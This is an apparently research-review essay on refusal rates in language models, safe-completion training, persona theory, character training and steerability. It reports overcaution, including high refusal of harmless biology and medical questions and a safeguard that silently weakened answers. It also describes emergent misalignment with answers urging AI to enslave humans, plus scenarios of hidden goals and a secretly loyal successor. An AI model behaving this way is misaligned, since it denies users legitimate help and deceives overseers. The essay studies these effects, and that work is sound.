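Developers report that their models rarely refuse harmless requests in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and safety. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of harmless requests and Claude Opus 4 refused 0.05%. In its 2026 cards, it described the rates as "very low" for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and as among the lowest of any recent model for Opus 5. However, the card for Sonnet 5 reports that, on coding requests related to cybersecurity, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

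Developers choose the prompts for their own tests, so comparisons on shared prompts are more informative. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models from three companies 5,914 harmless prompts from public refusal tests. It counted a reply as a refusal only if two other models both judged it to be one.

| Model | Developer | Harmless prompts refused | Share |
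|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 354 | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 394 | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 568 | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 774 | 13.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | OpenAI | 1,025 | 17.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 1,403 | 23.7% |

Many of these prompts were designed to provoke refusals, so the rates in ordinary use are much lower. The ranking also depends on how researchers identify refusals. Across the study's full set, which included harmful and controversial prompts, a search for stock refusal phrases counted 32.8% of GPT-5 mini's replies as refusals, while the two judges counted 20.9%. GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, which refuses more conversationally, the phrase search counted 7.0% and the judges 11.5%.

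A model that rarely refuses on average can still refuse often in one profession. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave Claude models 12 harmless biology prompts, five times each. Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. Twelve prompts are too few for a precise rate, but a biologist with questions like these would find Opus 4.7 close to useless for them. On the whole set of prompts, including the risky ones, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused less than 1% of the time. These low rates don't prove better judgement, since a model that answers dangerous requests will also have a low refusal rate. For some models, refusals also depended on framing. Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the whole set, but 86.7% when the researchers presented the same requests differently.

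### Blocks from separate classifiers

Many of the refusals users now see come from classifiers, which are filters outside the model. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Opus 5, and the model refused a further 6.2%. The classifier therefore accounted for nearly three-quarters of the over-refusals.

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions about diagnosing rare diseases, each time before producing any text. Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 answered all of them. On another medical test, Fable 5 had already produced substantial clinical reasoning on 39 of 305 refused items when the block took effect. Those 39 cases are unusually direct evidence of blocking, because the model had started work that the user never received.

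Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers interfered with *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict how text-based environments respond to actions. Fable 5 refused 80% of the items and Opus 5 refused 64%. Their successors, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, each refused about 41%. Refusals depended heavily on the subject. Fable 5.1 refused 374 of 526 items about code but only 11 of 334 about games.

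Sometimes the cause of a refusal is harder to guess. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a sure reward and a gamble. On one task, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure reward came first. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never refused. The choice was the same in either order, so the refusals must have depended on the wording. The refusal code did not include a reason, and the researchers could not investigate further. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in June 2026 the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch from Fable 5 to a weaker model, but got a normal answer shortly afterwards.

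When a block is visible, users know to look elsewhere. Fable 5's original safeguard on language-model development did not notify them. The system card, which Willison quotes at length, describes "interventions that limit Claude’s effectiveness" on such requests. Anthropic argued that this would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to build competing models. The company estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5's restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, by contrast, were designed to notify users and switch them to a less powerful model.

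Lambert objected that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned", as Understanding AI reports. Other critics worried that academic researchers could no longer measure the model properly. Someone who receives a deliberately weakened answer cannot tell it from the model's best effort, so in any test that triggers a hidden block, the ability can look as if it has been erased. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it chose to switch openly to Opus 4.8.

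### From flat refusals to safe completions

A developer can reduce the loss from trained refusals by changing what the training rewards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3, had learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. When a request for the specifications of a fireworks ignition circuit read like an engineering problem, o3 answered in full. It refused outright when asked for the same information in more suspicious words. One of these replies must have been wrong, since the information was equally useful or dangerous in both cases.

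Safe-completion training focuses on the answer instead. In the supervised stage, a reasoning model sees a request together with OpenAI's written policy for that type of content. It reasons about the policy and chooses among a full answer, general guidance without dangerous detail, and a refusal with an explanation and alternatives. Another model removes unsafe examples. OpenAI then trains a new model on the request, the reasoning and the answer, but not the policy text, so that it learns to apply the policy without having it in the prompt.

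In the reinforcement learning stage, one score measures how safe the answer is, *s*, and another how helpful it is, *h*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s.

With made-up scores, four possible answers to a risky request might compare as follows.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions with a few risky details | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
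| General explanation and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Under refusal training, the flat refusal would have counted as correct. Here it earns little, and the best strategy is to help as far as safety allows. Indirect help counts too, such as a clear reason for refusing or a legal way to reach the same goal. OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing and now judges an answer by whether it would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, a model may describe in general terms how car thieves work, but it should still refuse someone who says they intend to do harm.

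Yuan and colleagues made two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had another model grade the answers. The version trained on safe completions gave safer answers to dual-use prompts, which could serve either good or bad purposes. The two versions were similarly safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts. When only safe answers were compared, the version trained on safe completions was slightly more helpful on harmless and dual-use prompts, and scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on malicious prompts, on a scale from 1 to 4.

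Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained one in 30%, with the rest tied. GPT-5 beat o3 by similar margins, though those two models differ in much besides safety training. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less serious, with 14.7% moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

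These are OpenAI's own measurements, and the scoring scale overstates the largest gain in helpfulness. It gives a flat refusal 1 point and an answer with only safety information 2, so a polite refusal with advice scores higher even though the user still doesn't get what they asked for. The gain was small on harmless prompts, where over-refusal is the problem. Some users, such as a licensed fireworks engineer, get less help from GPT-5 than from o3, because GPT-5 declined to give figures for the ignition circuit and instead offered safety standards, a checklist for suppliers and a generic circuit model. Still, the controlled comparison shows that better training can make a model more helpful without making it less safe, so at least part of the earlier loss in helpfulness was avoidable.

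Other researchers have moved in the same direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing whether the model refuses.

### Skipping hard puzzles

Tuned models also sometimes decline tasks that carry no risk. *What if the very training designed to protect us*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an informal experiment with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Llama. Each model was asked to score as many points as possible on 20 very difficult maths puzzles. A right answer earned one point and a wrong answer earned none. In one version, the model could also use up to ten "lifelines" to skip puzzles, again for no points.

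Skipping could never improve the score, yet the tuned models typically skipped two or three puzzles, while a base version of Llama skipped none. Without lifelines, the tuned models attempted every puzzle. The post attributes the skipping to a "tension" between avoiding mistakes and being helpful, and argues that safety training may cause misbehaviour.

The evidence is thin. The post's author repeated the experiment more than 40 times but tested only one base model. That model may have just continued the text with answers, ignoring the offer of lifelines, rather than followed a rational strategy. A tuned chatbot called Monday also skipped nothing, so tuning doesn't always produce the habit of skipping. Skipping also had little effect on the expected score. If a model has a 2% chance of solving each of three puzzles, it loses an average of 0.06 points by skipping all three.

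Learned caution explains the results at least as well. Training often favours admitting uncertainty over making a confident mistake, and a model could keep doing this in a game where mistakes carry no penalty. This fits the finding that the models skipped more when they saw the correct answer after each puzzle, since they had just seen evidence of their own failures. They also used different numbers of lifelines depending on how many were available. The post presents this as evidence against a fixed confidence threshold, but a model may treat the number offered as a hint about how many to use.

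The experiment doesn't separate safety training from the rest of post-training. Since the tuned models attempted every puzzle when they had no lifelines, their skipping looks like a change in default behavior. Whether skipping is a fault depends on the task. In this game it gives up a small chance of a point, but on a medical question it could prevent a confident wrong answer.

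## How training forms the assistant's character

A company can teach a model to refuse without determining much else about how it behaves. Whether training also forms a character, as defenders of safety training claim, depends partly on what a base model is before it becomes an assistant.

### A predictor that can play many characters

A network that predicts text has to predict the people who write it. It can continue an angry letter better if it represents what the writer wants, what she knows and how she phrases things.

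janus built a theory on this idea in the 2022 essay *Simulators*. The theory separates the simulator, which is the network that continues the text, from the simulacra, which are the characters that appear in it. janus compared the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern everything a person does but have no aims of their own. On this view there is no single answer to what a base model wants. A text that opens like a sermon calls up a character with different wants from one that opens like a ransom note.

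A base model can already act as a rough assistant. In 2021, Askell and colleagues put 14 sample conversations before the user's question, which made a helpful answer the most likely continuation. After post-training, the model acts as an assistant without the samples.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, all of Anthropic, developed this idea into an explicit account of today's assistants in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They claim that a network learns in pre-training to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and the AI systems of science fiction. Post-training then refines the network's model of one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine what users see.

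In the strictest version of the account, every training example is evidence about who is speaking. For two possible characters A and B,

new odds of A over B = old odds × (probability that A would give this answer) / (probability that B would).

Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the assistant is a conscientious programmer rather than a malicious one, and that a malicious programmer is ten times as likely to write code with a hidden flaw. One example of such code lowers the odds to 100 to 1, and six examples lower them to 1 to 1,000.

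The formula for RLHF is similar, but it reweights the answers to one prompt, while the rule above reweights characters. A change of character affects the answers to every prompt, so we can use the rule to predict how training generalises. Real training doesn't follow the rule exactly, and Marks and colleagues think the strict version is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

Several observations fit the looser account. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

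Assistants also sometimes describe themselves as human. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model went on to name the goal as making paperclips, a common goal of rogue AIs in stories. Anthropic's training seems unlikely to have rewarded any of this.

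These anecdotes are weak evidence on their own, since "our ancestors" may just be the usual way to write about evolution. Measurements inside models are more convincing. Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' internal states that separates the assistant from other characters, with helpful, professional human types close to the assistant's end. The base versions of the same models already have this direction, so post-training didn't create it. Pushing a model away from the assistant's end makes it behave as though it were not an AI assistant. Marks and colleagues caution that features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would overestimate how common the inherited ones are.

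Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a system's behaviour the Assistant persona explains. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is like a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off.

Between these extremes, training might produce a simple mechanism for switching characters. Suppose a company trains a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a liar, or it could learn to switch, for those questions only, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. Either would mislead users, but in the second case no character lies, so a check of the Assistant's honesty would find nothing wrong.

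One experiment counts against the idea that a trained model is still a neutral simulator. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin. On heads, the user would ask about a harmless dice problem, and on tails, the user would ask for help poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the user's report of the toss, and it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. A similar bias appeared across 50 versions of the message, while the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text it wasn't supposed to be writing. Either the network has acquired preferences of its own, or the character's traits affect everything the network writes, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

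### Character training, step by step

In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya and colleagues published an open version of the character training that Anthropic had described for Claude. They applied this three-step method to small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models that had already learned to follow instructions.

1. The developers write a constitution by hand. It contains 10 to 15 statements in the first person, such as, to invent one, "I tell people the truth even when they hope for something else."
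2. A stronger model reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The model in training answers the same prompts without seeing the constitution. DPO then trains it to prefer the stronger model's answers to its own.
3. The model writes reflections on itself and holds conversations with itself, and the developers fine-tune it on this text.

After training, the model should show the character without a constitution in the prompt. Maiya and colleagues trained 11 characters, including loving, sarcastic, mathematical and deliberately misaligned ones.

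*Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous draft, measured what else changed in the Qwen model. It used *EigenBench* (2025), a method in which models compare how well one another's answers to moral dilemmas fit a constitution, with the authorship of each answer hidden. The method gives more weight to judgments from models that score well themselves. On the scale used, a 400-point lead means a tenfold higher score.

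On average, training on a constitution raised the model's score for that constitution by 156 points, making it about 2.5 times as high. The method therefore mostly produces the intended traits, but it also changes others. Training on any of the ten constitutions other than goodness, including the loving one, lowered the model's goodness score. Training on goodness added only 15 points, probably because the Qwen model had already been trained to be helpful, honest and harmless.

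The oddest result is that the model trained on the sarcasm constitution gained more in misalignment score over the starting model (140 points) than the model trained on the misalignment constitution did (115 points). Putting the sarcasm constitution in a prompt did not have this effect, because the judges saw the prompted answers as an obvious performance. The misalignment scores are less certain than the others because EigenBench assumes that models that fit a constitution are also good judges of it, and a misaligned model may be a poor judge.

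All of these experiments began with models already trained as assistants. They show that training can alter an assistant's character in ways its developers did not choose, but not how that character first forms from a base model.

### Why Anthropic explains its values

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Willison says it is over 35,000 tokens long, and that before that a user had gotten Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce such a document. Anthropic's Amanda Askell then confirmed that the document was part of the model's training.

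The constitution absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. For most other matters, Anthropic prefers to explain the values it wants the model to hold and rely on good judgement, rather than give it a list of rules. Rules can't anticipate every situation, and following one rigidly when that defeats its purpose leads to bad results. Anthropic grants, though, that rules are more predictable, easier to check and harder for a manipulative user to argue away.

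Another of Anthropic's reasons concerns how training generalises. Its example is a rule that the model should always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotions. If the model is trained to follow this rule even when the advice doesn't help the person, it may learn that it is the kind of assistant that cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person. That trait could then appear in conversations that have nothing to do with emotions.

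Marks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to secrets. A model that must not reveal its system prompt could be trained to falsely deny knowing its contents or to say that it can't disclose them. Both answers keep the secret, but rewarding the denial is evidence that the assistant lies. They also see the constitution as describing a kind of AI that is rare in fiction, such as one comfortable with people switching it off or modifying it, so that post-training can draw out such a character.

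If Anthropic is right, crude safety training damages an assistant's character as well as its individual answers. A critic who finds assistants defensive and preachy could argue that years of rewarding rote disclaimers made them that way. However, this effect is only a prediction in Anthropic's constitution. The main experimental evidence for it comes from researchers who deliberately trained a model to do something bad.

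### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 exchanges in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contain nothing about ethics, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model grade the answers.

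On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Some of these answers recommended that AI enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) reports the effect in smaller models too, with Qwen coding models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters giving harmful or toxic answers to about 4.7% of prompts.

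Training on secure code did not make models misaligned, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had asked for, for example for a computer security class. The requested code was just as flawed, so the misalignment came from what the flaws implied about an assistant that inserted them unasked. Other researchers later turned this finding into a remedy called inoculation prompting, which rewrites the training prompt to request the bad behaviour. A model that complies is then following instructions, so its answer is no longer a sign of malice.

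Marks and colleagues also describe a study by Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, who looked inside versions of GPT-4o that fine-tuning had made misaligned. They found a feature that becomes more active after the fine-tuning and that also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Turning the feature up strengthened the misbehaviour, and turning it down weakened it. This suggests that the fine-tuning drew on a character the model could already play.

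Training on a few thousand examples of one narrow task therefore changed broad traits, which is good evidence for shaping. Developers can't assume they will get the change they wanted. Still, even on the selected questions, about four in five answers were not misaligned, so the training made another character more likely without fully replacing the old one. *Side Effects of Character Training* summarises a hypothesis by Soligo and colleagues that training reaches a broadly bad character more easily than an otherwise good one with a single bad habit.

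### Adding stories about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether good behaviour can also spread, and whether it can start before post-training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI. For two others, they added synthetic news articles, research papers, lectures, science fiction and other documents, which made up about 1% of the training text. Each document described an AI in a high-stakes situation. The AI behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

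The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two options. In one scenario, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The researchers based some scenarios on articles and others on textbooks, and wrote synthetic documents only for those based on articles. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned option when prompted to act as an AI assistant.

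| Text about AI in training | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that stories about bad AI make a model bad, especially as the rise didn't appear on the textbook scenarios. The fall to 9% is large, and the fall to 6% shows that the effect carried over to scenarios without matching documents. But choosing the better of two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task, and models of this size can't carry out such tasks.

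Tice and colleagues then post-trained every model the same way, on 2.15 million conversations followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). When a prompt also asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had trained on stories of good AI. Adding the stories only in the last tenth of base-model training, or even the last hundredth, gave most of the benefit.

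How much ability the models lost depended on when the good stories were added. The average score on seven tests was 49% for the ordinary model, 45% for the model with good stories throughout and 47% for the two with late additions. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax. That understates the loss for the model with good stories throughout, which scored 74% on easy science questions, compared with 85% for the ordinary model, and 55% on physical common sense, compared with 66%. The late additions avoided most of the loss in science but lowered the MMLU score from 53% to 47%. Each model had only one training run, so chance may account for some of the differences. The good stories also did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

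These results complicate the claim that a base model has no character. It has no single character, but when a prompt casts it as an AI assistant, it already tends towards the behavior that its training text makes likely for such an assistant. Post-training starts from that tendency.

### Is the character only half written?

*the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025) argues that developers have left the assistant's character badly underspecified. The first base models that researchers asked to play a helpful AI had no text about a real one to learn from. They had a few instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, and had to make up the rest of the character. Text about those early assistants, along with researchers' warnings that AI would turn against people, then entered the training data of later models and filled some of the gaps.

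This criticism is that training forms too little of a character, which is nearly the opposite of the charge of lobotomy. In the discussion of *the void*, nostalgebraist adds that developers are always "making some guy with some set of traits", whether or not they mean to, so all alignment training is character training. If refusals followed from a character that users knew, users could predict them. Developers who instead present training as making something more compliant encourage the assistant to talk about a truer self that existed before training, though nostalgebraist objects that there was no such self.

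In *Humans Are Voids Too*, Kind (2025) replies that people also speak as characters they have chosen, for example in improvised theatre or when they adjust how they talk to suit the people around them. The comparison is imperfect because hunger, tiredness and loneliness limit the parts a person can play, and a base model has no obvious equivalent.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed with most of the essay but doubted that warnings about AI do much harm. He guessed that they might shift the odds between a good and a bad character by a factor of about four, while post-training shifts them by many factors of ten. Others answered that this comparison works only for characters that behave differently during training. If a sincere assistant and a scheming one would give the same answer to every training prompt, the ratio in the odds rule is 1, so post-training leaves their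 odds where earlier text set them.

Tice and colleagues' results give some support to both sides. After post-training, the model with added stories of bad AI chose the misaligned option less often than the ordinary model, so training on such stories need not do lasting harm. But when the researchers added these stories late in training, the harm persisted. They also did not use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards or constitutional AI in post-training, and companies now use much more of both.

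### What heavy reinforcement learning might change

Some critics of the persona view argue that reinforcement learning on this scale builds new mechanisms in a network and doesn't just select among characters. They point out that researchers who trace how a model answers a question about restaurants find a mechanism for restaurants, not one for predicting what a helpful AI would say about them. Defenders reply that the second mechanism would be of little use, because knowing that a network is predicting the assistant hardly narrows down what the assistant will say. They add that models do contain representations of the assistant's traits, and that changing these representations changes the assistant's behaviour.

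Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour with no characters to draw on. Programs that started from random weights have learned to play chess and Go better than any person. For language models, the evidence that Marks and colleagues cite is mixed. One group found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pre-training text, while another found that small models trained on hard chess puzzles seem to gain new abilities. Marks and colleagues expect that the persona account may weaken as post-training grows, though they saw no sign of this in 2025.

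nostalgebraist may have noticed one since. In April 2026, nostalgebraist (2026), in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, wrote that models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 sound less generic than older assistants but seem less coherent as characters. This is an impression from reading samples, as the title admits, and reinforcement learning is only one possible cause.

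A persona made of human traits may also fail to guide systems far more capable than people. Pre-training text contains nothing written by a superintelligence, only lines that people wrote for imaginary ones. Suppose a model makes many attempts at a very hard problem and training rewards the best. The parts of the network that predict human writers fit the ordinary attempts better than the exceptional ones, so repeated rounds would weaken those parts and strengthen whatever produced the exceptional reasoning. The persona might then lose its influence on the model's behavior as the model became most powerful.

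The main reply is that rewarding correct answers mostly strengthens a model's skills rather than its aims, and that developers can alternate this training with character training to preserve the model's traits. Neither side has tested its prediction on models much stronger than today's. Until someone does, success in shaping today's assistants is weak evidence of how the same methods would affect those models.

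### Does choosing one character remove the others?

If post-training works by selecting a character, the characters it doesn't select should still be in the network, and much of the evidence suggests they are. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a conversation. The model treated the request as a line in a programmer's notebook file and continued the file, as a base model might. Other researchers found that asking an assistant to repeat one word many times can eventually make it produce text that resembles pre-training data. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, emotional conversations could move a model away from its usual assistant character. In a case of emergent misalignment, 6,000 examples were enough to bring out a character in GPT-4o that OpenAI had not intended.

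Some characters are much harder to bring out with a prompt, however. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, it always changed the subject, even though the text was not a conversation. *Side Effects of Character Training* found a milder resistance in the Qwen model. It tested versions of the model trained to be loving, sarcastic or misaligned, using prompts for each of those characters. The trained character accounted for 95% of the differences in how loving the answers were, and the prompt for 5%. For misalignment, the prompt accounted for 57%. A loving prompt removed most of the misaligned model's bad traits, while sarcastic and misaligned prompts barely affected the loving model.

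That asymmetry is welcome to a company worried about misuse, but a novelist may see it as blocking if the loving model can no longer write a convincing villain on request. The test doesn't show whether it can, because it measured how models respond to moral dilemmas, and a model could stay kind in its own answers while still writing a cruel character well.

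## Whether a trained model can still understand views it does not favour

Critics who say that training makes models less wise seldom explain what would count as evidence, but part of their claim can be tested. To give wise advice, an adviser must understand positions they don't hold, be candid with the person asking, and judge when a rule doesn't fit the case. Researchers have measured how well models take up other positions, and they have studied candour by measuring its opposite, sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user who is wrong. Neither line of research tests judgement about rules. Anthropic relies on that judgement when it explains its values to Claude instead of writing a longer list of prohibitions.

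### Training on one side of a disagreement

Dierking and colleagues, who found that a taught cultural preference spreads to new topics, also measured how well a model can still take the opposite side. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions that GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. Each question offers two actions that express opposite poles of a cultural value. The six values come from Geert Hofstede's research on national cultures: acceptance of hierarchy, individualism, avoidance of uncertainty, competitive achievement, long-term orientation and indulgence. One question, for example, asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Both answers to such a question are reasonable, so a model that can no longer give one of them has lost something a user might want.

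The researchers trained a separate copy of a model towards each pole of each value, for twelve runs per model. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They then tested each copy on questions held out of training, using several kinds of prompt. A neutral prompt showed the model's default answer. A steering prompt described one pole as a principle and told the model to answer by it, even if that went against its usual advice. A recognition prompt gave the same description and asked only which action matched it. A question counted as steerable, or as recognised, only if the model got it right for both poles, so random guessing would pass about a quarter of the questions.

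The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1 over its twelve runs. The default starts at 50% because the runs towards opposite poles cancel out.

| Stage | Chooses the trained side by default | Steerable to both sides | Recognises both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After supervised fine-tuning on one side | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition only | 90% | 95% | 94% |

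Most of the damage came early. After 48 of more than 1,300 updates, steerability had already dropped to 27%.

How much a model lost depended on the strength of the KL penalty, which limits how far training changes the model. With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini chose the trained side nearly every time at every penalty strength. But steerability and recognition both stayed above 80% under the strongest penalty (β = 2) and fell below 25% under the weakest (β = 0.05). A model can therefore choose one side almost every time by default and still take the other on request. However, the weakest penalty is within the range that Slocum and colleagues report as typical.

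The results for RLHF were less consistent. As the penalty weakened from β = 0.2 to β = 0.001, the share of default answers on the trained side rose from 52% to 92%. At the weakest penalty, preference data that favoured one side by only 75 to 25 produced about the same share (93%), as expected if RLHF amplifies majorities, and a 55 to 45 split produced 70%. When the models answered in their own words, a weaker penalty if anything made them more steerable. Depending on the penalty, a language model judge rejected between 7% and 34% of the written answers as malformed, so some of these runs probably damaged the model's general competence as well as its grasp of a particular view.

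### "Can't" and "won't"

A model that doesn't answer from the other side may be unable to tell what that side would choose, or it may be able to tell and still not choose it. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. Suppose a model told to answer as a collectivist picks the individualist action. This is a "won't" failure if the model correctly identifies the collectivist action, and a "can't" failure otherwise. Of the questions on which steering failed, most were "can't" failures and only a small share were "won't" failures.

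The researchers then trained the twelve fine-tuned Llama models on recognition questions alone, covering both poles. A small number of updates brought both recognition and steerability above 90%, although the training included no steering prompts. In ten of the twelve models, the trained side remained the default on at least 92% of questions. The clearest exception was a model trained towards short-term thinking, which afterwards chose that side only 35% of the time. Dierking and colleagues don't claim that losing recognition causes the loss of steerability. The two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so practice on one may have helped directly with the other.

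"Can't" may also be too strong. The fine-tuned Llama passed only 11% of recognition questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A model with a fixed habit of choosing the trained option would produce this result, because it would get one pole right and the other wrong on almost every question. The written answers also suggest habit more than ignorance. The judge scored them on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 means the model fully followed the steering instruction. When told to argue against its training, Llama scored 6.28 before fine-tuning and 4.89 after 1,314 updates. By then it was steerable on only 0.7% of the multiple-choice versions of the same questions. It argued the other side less well than before, but it still had some idea of what that side holds.

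A second experiment, with real opinions, found a weaker link between recognition and steering. It used 719 political questions from Pew Research Center surveys on which most very liberal Democrats disagree with most very conservative Republicans. Before fine-tuning, the model recognised both groups' answers on 13% of held-out questions but was steerable on 46%, so it often followed an instruction without passing the recognition test. Fine-tuning on one group's answers made that group's view the default on 93% of questions and lowered steerability to 31%, but raised recognition to 33%. Recognition training then raised both measures to about 65%, while that group's view remained the default on 90% of questions.

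Light training brought the missing ability back, so the one-sided training had blocked it rather than erased it. Users still lose the ability, because they can rewrite a prompt but usually can't retrain the model. This supports the critics' claim that some answers become unavailable even to people who ask for them. Defenders can reply that the repair took little training and left most of the default in place, so developers could prevent this loss without giving up the values they want.

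Neither side can apply these percentages to a commercial assistant. Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained models on one side of each disagreement, with a single run per setting. They say the experiment is not meant to describe deployed models, whose training combines many values and goals.

### Steerability in released models

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three released models, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, on tasks that require adapting to a particular person or source. In one task, the model is given someone's answers to earlier questions in the World Values Survey and has to predict that person's next answer.

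On tests of adapting, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only 7. Two of the 7 gains came from predicting which chatbot replies a person would prefer, which is close to what instruction tuning trains models to do. On ordinary tests of ability, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The loss is specific to adapting, so a developer who looked only at the ordinary tests would miss it.

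Many of the losses in accuracy are small. On the World Values Survey task, Gemma's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 40.4% after tuning. The probability it assigned to a person's actual answer fell much more, typically from about 22% to less than 2%. A model that assigns so little probability to answers that real people give is a poor basis for advising someone whose outlook is unusual.

Sorensen and colleagues also tried a different kind of post-training, in which they fine-tuned base models to predict many answers from the same person or source, one after another. The models had to keep several possibilities open and update as examples arrived. On held-out tasks, they usually matched the base models at adapting and sometimes did better, so post-training doesn't have to reduce steerability. But because this training began from the base models, the result doesn't show whether the ordinary instruction-tuned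 versions had kept the ability. The study also compares models before and after all of post-training, so it can't show how much of the loss comes from safety data.

### Partisan views inside Llama

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, looked at what happens to political views inside Llama 3.1 8B. In earlier work, Tam had trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. That work used the Instruct version of the model, which had been through all of Meta's post-training. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, the probe scored the Republican one higher about 93% of the time. The model must therefore still represent the difference between the two parties' language, even though it rarely sounds partisan.

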